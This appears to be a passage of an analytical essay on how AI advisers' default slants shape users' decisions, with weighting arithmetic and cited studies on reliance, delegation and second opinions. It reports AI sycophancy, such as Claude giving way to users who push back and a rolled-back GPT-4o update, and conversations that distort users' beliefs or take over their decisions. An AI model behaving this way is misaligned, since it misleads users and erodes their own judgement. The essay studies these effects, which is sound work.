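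The sceptic's best answer is that the people who face rare and important decisions are usually not ordinary customers. Governments, armies and large companies can test a model on invented crises before they buy it, and they have lawyers and staff who will disagree with its advice. They can also write their own instructions for the model. This limits the developer's influence in situations the buyer has anticipated. But testing can miss even ordinary requests. Google had tested and tuned Gemini's image generator and still overlooked requests for historical scenes.

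Forethought's other main argument is path dependence. People's expectations will depend on the systems they have used, so early defaults could shape what customers later demand. People used to advisers with ethical commitments may be horrified by one that helps with anything legal, while people used to obedient advisers may resent one that raises objections. Either expectation could sustain itself, because companies would build products to meet it and lawmakers would regulate with it in mind. Defaults could also persist because companies reuse training data and use older models to help develop newer ones.

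Sceptics can point out that AI defaults have so far been easy to reverse. OpenAI undid the GPT-4o update within days, and xAI repeatedly rewrote Grok's instructions in a single month. Opinions of technology change too, and Forethought itself cites major shifts in attitudes to nuclear power and facial recognition. But a company can change a model faster than its users change their expectations. In August 2025, many of the people who wanted GPT-4o back had got used to its manner by talking to it, so OpenAI's own default had partly created the demand that the company gave in to.

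## Does discounting shrink as advisers improve and reliance grows?

People who get used to an adviser may also give it more weight, and if the adviser is improving, they have good reason to. The best weight depends on the size of the adviser's errors relative to the user's. Suppose an aide's scores for health bills are typically off by 20 points, a variance of 400. If the adviser is just as error-prone, the aide should give its advice a weight of 0.5. If the adviser's error variance falls to a quarter of the aide's, the best weight rises to 400/(400 + 100) = 0.8, and at a tenth it is 400/(400 + 40) ≈ 0.91. As the adviser improves, an aide who follows this rule and suspects no slant passes on more of any slant in the advice.

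Suspicion lowers the weight. An aide who thinks the advice may lean by 10 points, but doesn't know which way, should add 10² = 100 to the adviser's error variance. The table shows how far an actual slant of 10 points moves the aide in each case:

| Adviser's error variance | Weight, no suspicion | Shift | Weight, slant suspected | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same as the aide's | 0.50 | 5.0 points | 0.44 | 4.4 points |
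| A quarter of the aide's | 0.80 | 8.0 points | 0.67 | 6.7 points |
| A tenth of the aide's | 0.91 | 9.1 points | 0.74 | 7.4 points |

Suspicion removes about a ninth of the shift in the top row and nearly a fifth in the bottom row, because the slant makes up more of the remaining error in the bottom row. It also limits the weight this aide should give the adviser to 400/(400 + 100) = 0.8, however accurate the adviser becomes in other respects. But the suspicious aide in the bottom row still passes on more of the slant than the trusting aide in the top row.

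Both aides are acting reasonably. In the bottom row, the trusting aide's typical error is about 11 points, including the slant, compared with 20 points without advice. An aide who gave up the adviser to avoid its slant would write worse memos. If 1,000 aides face choices spread evenly over 100 points, as in the earlier example, the slant changes about 50 memos with the adviser in the top row and about 91 with the better adviser in the bottom row.

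Sceptics can answer that real people give advice much less weight than this. In the judge-advisor experiments, describing an adviser as high-quality raised the average weight only from 0.37 to 0.48. A better answer is that slants may shrink along with other errors. If the slant fell in proportion to the adviser's typical error, it would be 5 points in the second row and about 3.2 in the third. The trusting aide would then move by 4.0 and 2.9 points, so the developer's influence would fall as the adviser improved.

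Whether slants shrink probably depends on whether anyone measures them. Developers can find factual errors by comparing answers with the truth, but there is no answer key for which health bill matters most. Anthropic has measured one kind of bias, agreement with users who want advice about their relationships. Its *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.7 showed half as much of this bias as Opus 4.6. Anthropic had trained the newer model on examples of the problem, but it can't say how much of the improvement came from that training.

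### How many people ask AI for advice?

About half of American adults (49%) have used a chatbot, up from 33% in 2024, according to Good Morning America's account of a Pew Research Center survey. Pew's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026), which surveyed 5,119 adults in February, found that about a quarter used chatbots daily and 38% of employed adults used them for tasks at work. Far fewer used them for news (13%) or emotional support (about 10%).

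Many people use AI to edit a text or look up a fact, so use doesn't always mean taking advice. The United Nations University's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use*, which summarizes a study of ChatGPT messages, reports that 49% were classed as seeking information or advice and 40% as getting a task done. Belshaw, in *Asking, Doing, or Expressing?*, quotes the study's finding that requests for information or advice are growing faster. At work, making decisions and solving problems ranked among the five most common uses in nearly all occupations, including management.

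Anthropic used a much narrower definition, counting only conversations in which people asked what they should do in their own lives, such as whether to take a job. These made up about 6% of a sample of Claude conversations from March and April 2026, or roughly 38,000. Just over half concerned health or careers. Some users told Claude they had come to it because they couldn't reach or afford a professional. Human advisers might otherwise have had almost no influence on these users, so nearly all of Claude's influence would be additional.

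The evidence on officials consists mostly of individual cases like that of Germany's digital minister. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) cites a report that members of the House of Commons appear to use AI to help write political speeches. Someone who reads out an AI-drafted speech adopts almost all of its wording, although they may have decided what to argue beforehand. These cases show that people with power receive AI advice, but not how much weight they give it.

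### Does the weight rise with use?

Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind tested this in *Tailored to you*, which had 992 people talk to a language model about their personal relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day on five consecutive days. One group's model had access to the earlier conversations, a second group's had a profile based on a long questionnaire, and a third group's started with no information about them. After each session, participants rated the model and said how likely they were to accept and act on its suggestions.

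Participants' willingness to take the advice rose by 0.08 standard deviations per session, or about a third of a standard deviation from the first day to the fifth. Their ratings of the model's competence rose about twice as fast. These standard deviations exclude stable differences between people, so the changes would look smaller if compared with those differences. The rise happened with all three models, so mere exposure seems to have mattered more than personalisation.

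After the first session, both personalised groups were less willing to take the advice than the third group, by 0.35 and 0.41 standard deviations. The model with a memory had no stored information about its users yet, so they can't have been reacting to that. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that the model's instructions on how to personalise may explain the difference. Developers choose those instructions, which seem to have changed people's willingness to take advice more than four further days of use did.

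This is fairly weak evidence that w grows. Participants reported their willingness, and nobody checked what they did. Every group used an AI, so the experiment can't separate the effects of the conversations from those of answering the same questions five days in a row. People who disliked the experience may also have been among the 10% who dropped out. Still, the direction of the change is evidence against the idea that people become warier of AI advice as the novelty wears off, at least within a week.

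Akbulut and colleagues also asked participants how comfortable they would be seeking advice from other people. After five days, participants who used the model with memory or the unpersonalised model reported being less comfortable than before asking acquaintances, friends and experts. Those whose model had the questionnaire profile did not show this decline for friends or experts. If the decline is real and lasts, advisers could gain influence without any increase in w, because users would hear fewer competing views.

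Anthropic has looked for the extreme cases, in which users hand over their judgement. Sharma and colleagues, a team of four that included two Anthropic researchers, analysed 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025. They had a language model rate how far each conversation could distort the user's beliefs, replace the user's value judgements or take over the user's decisions. The table gives approximate rates from Anthropic's summary of the research:

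| What the AI could distort or take over | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs about reality | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgements | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Decisions and actions | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |

In the last row, a moderate case is someone who regularly leaves significant decisions to the AI, and a severe case is someone who does so with many decisions in different parts of life. Together they make up about 0.9% of conversations. That is rare, but the total includes many programming conversations, where the issue hardly arises. The rate of moderate or severe potential of any kind was about 3% in conversations about law and government and highest in those about relationships. Sharma and colleagues assume, for illustration, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day. At 0.9%, about 900,000 of those would be moderate or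 severe cases of the kind in the last row.

These rates are imprecise because, although over 95% of the model's ratings fell within one level of a human's, neighbouring levels can differ in frequency by a factor of ten or more. The first row is also weak evidence about developer influence, because the AI was mostly confirming what users already believed. The second row fits the critics' case better, because Claude often told people in those conversations that a partner was "toxic" or that they should leave, and users seldom objected. A model's defaults determine whether it gives such verdicts or asks users what they value.

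Sharma and colleagues looked for a trend in more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down. The share with moderate or severe potential rose between late 2024 and late 2025, with a sharp increase around June. It also rose within the topics most prone to the problem, so a shift in what people talk about can't fully explain the increase.

But the rise may not mean that people rely on Claude more. As models make fewer basic mistakes, users have less reason to send feedback about them, so other kinds of conversations make up a larger share of the sample. Signs that people had acted on a distorted belief or sent a message they regretted became more common in the summer, then less common again. So the best long-run data on reliance are consistent with growing deference but can't establish it.

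### What happens to people's own judgement?

If people practise a skill less because an AI does it for them, their own errors may grow, which would raise the best weight on advice even if the adviser stays the same. Suppose the aide's typical error grows from 20 points to 25 while the adviser's stays at 10. The best weight rises from 0.8 to 625/(625 + 100) ≈ 0.86. The increase is small because the aide was already relying heavily on the adviser.

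Losing the ability to notice a bad recommendation would matter more. Sharma and colleagues argue that losing a skill doesn't necessarily leave people with less control over their lives. Someone who forgets how to navigate by the stars but has satellite navigation can still go where they want. The loss is harmful when people need the skill to see the facts accurately, judge what matters to them or act on it. For example, an aide who can no longer tell which bills might pass can no longer check the adviser's recommendations about them.

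Neither Akbulut's team nor Sharma's tested whether people's unaided judgement got worse. The study of radiologists who saw wrong suggestions from a supposed AI offers a hint, since the inexperienced ones lost far more accuracy than the very experienced ones. But it compared different people at one point in time, so it does not show that using AI weakened anyone's skill.

Even people who keep their skills could check less as an adviser becomes more accurate, because they would find fewer mistakes. A user who checks one answer in 20 finds a mistake about once in every 200 answers if the adviser is wrong once in 10. If the adviser improves to one error in 100, the user finds a mistake about once in every 2,000 answers and may reasonably stop checking. Stopping saves time on factual questions, where errors have become rare, but it also removes a chance to notice a slant, which may be as large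 as before.

### When does "they can override it" stop applying?

To override a recommendation, a person has to see it before it takes effect, and delegation removes that step. If an aide asks an AI agent to cut a list of 40 bills to a dozen and reads only the result, the aide can reorder the dozen but can't reject the agent's decision to drop the other 28 without knowing what they were.

In the model, delegation sets w, the weight given to the advice, to 1, so a 10-point slant moves the outcome by 10 points. Delegation adds little to the effect of a moderate slant if the aide already gave the advice a weight of 0.91. It adds more to the effect of a large slant, because nobody is there to notice that the agent's choice is strange and trust it less.

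For an opinion piece in Salon (2025), its writers asked ChatGPT 100 times to recommend a Baskin-Robbins ice cream flavour, posing as a different customer each time. ChatGPT named one of the same two flavours 96 times, which shows how one default can reach many people. A customer can still order something else, but an agent sent to buy the ice cream would almost always buy one of those two.

*The Basic B**** Effect* (Matz, Klugescheid and colleagues, 2025) studied this kind of convergence in more detail. The 110,000 choices from 1,000 people in its first study were Facebook pages that Americans had followed, taken from an app active between 2007 and 2012, so nobody had delegated a choice to an AI. The researchers repeatedly gave GPT-4o two pages that the same person had followed and asked it to pick one. Its picks were more popular than random picks from the same pairs, by about 0.2 standard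 deviations when it had no information about the person and 0.08 when it had a profile. Since the person had chosen both pages, the model had little opportunity to make a bad choice.

Their second study is more relevant to delegation. 348 people each picked 10 to 15 films, books or podcasts from catalogues of 150. Some saw the catalogue in random order, while others saw it sorted by ChatGPT, which had information about some of them but not others. The sorting barely changed how unusual or varied their choices were. The researchers then had an AI agent choose the same number of items for each person. When the agent knew nothing about the person, the items it chose were far more popular than those people had chosen for themselves, by 2.2 standard deviations.

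The contrast supports both sides. An AI that only arranged the options hardly influenced people who made their own choices, as sceptics would predict, but when the AI did the choosing, its choices directly reflected its preference for popular items. The comparison somewhat exaggerates the effect of delegation, because sorting a catalogue is a weaker influence than recommending something and arguing for it, and few people would have an agent choose films without telling it anything about their tastes.

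Agents given a summary of a person's ChatGPT history chose items 0.74 standard deviations less popular than the person's own picks. Personalisation therefore removed the shared pull towards popular items, which would otherwise add up across users. But people with unusual tastes were generally no more likely to get unusual picks, except when the agent had seen their actual choices in the same field. Agents also chose more popular and less varied items when they picked one at a time than when they picked the whole set at once. Few users would think to specify which method to use, so the developer's default would usually apply.

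Sceptics can reply that people who delegate still give instructions and can cancel a booking or return a purchase. That reply holds for choices people notice and can easily reverse. But defaults apply where the instructions don't specify what to do, and a person who delegates hundreds of small choices will inspect few of them.

### What could keep the weight down?

A second opinion helps a lot if the second adviser doesn't share the first one's slant. If the aide consults the accurate adviser from the bottom row of the first table and an equally accurate rival with independent errors, they should give each a weight of about 0.48 and keep 0.05 for their own view. If only one adviser has the 10-point slant, the aide moves by 4.8 points, about half as far as with that adviser alone. If both have it, the aide moves by 9.5 points, slightly further than with one slanted adviser alone. Rival models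 share many errors on factual questions, so the practical benefit probably falls between these two cases.

Researchers know less about how often people seek second opinions. In Anthropic's study of personal guidance, 22% of people mentioned seeking support elsewhere, from family, friends, professionals or digital sources. The true share is probably higher, because people can seek other support without mentioning it to a chatbot. Anthropic says it can't tell from the transcripts whether Claude changed anyone's mind or whom people would have asked instead.

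Users also argue with the adviser. They pushed back in 21% of conversations about relationships and in 15% of other conversations. Claude was sycophantic in 18% of conversations where users pushed back, compared with 9% where they didn't. Giving way like this weakens the adviser's slant whether or not the user is right. A developer who trains the adviser not to give way will usually improve its advice, but will also make its remaining defaults harder for users to change.

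Quick feedback is the best tested of the protections. Students who learned the right answers relied less on an assistant that kept getting them wrong. As advisers improve, feedback becomes less useful against a slant because it will mostly confirm that the adviser deserves trust. People also react to poor reasoning without being told the answer. Akbulut and colleagues cite an experiment by Landes and co-authors (2026) in which people seldom adopted moral advice that came with bad justifications. But a capable model will rarely justify its advice badly, even when the advice is slanted.

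General distrust of AI companies might cause the suspicion that lowers the weight in the first table. In Pew's 2026 survey, 59% of Americans distrusted companies to handle AI responsibly, according to The Next Web's *Half of Americans now use AI chatbots* (2026). Chatbot use has grown anyway, but many of the distrustful may be among the 51% who don't use chatbots. We can infer from these two figures only that at least about 8% of adults both use chatbots and distrust the companies. We also can't tell from the survey whether those people give the advice less weight.

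The studies of growing reliance looked at people deciding alone, so they did not test the review procedures that organisations can add. A reviewer who asks the same model would miss most of its slant. A more promising rule would have the aide rank the bills before opening the chatbot. Participants in judge-advisor experiments always make a first estimate before seeing the advice, which may partly explain why they move only about 40% of the way to it. An aide who asks the chatbot first has no ranking of their own to stick to, and the senator has nothing to compare the memo with.
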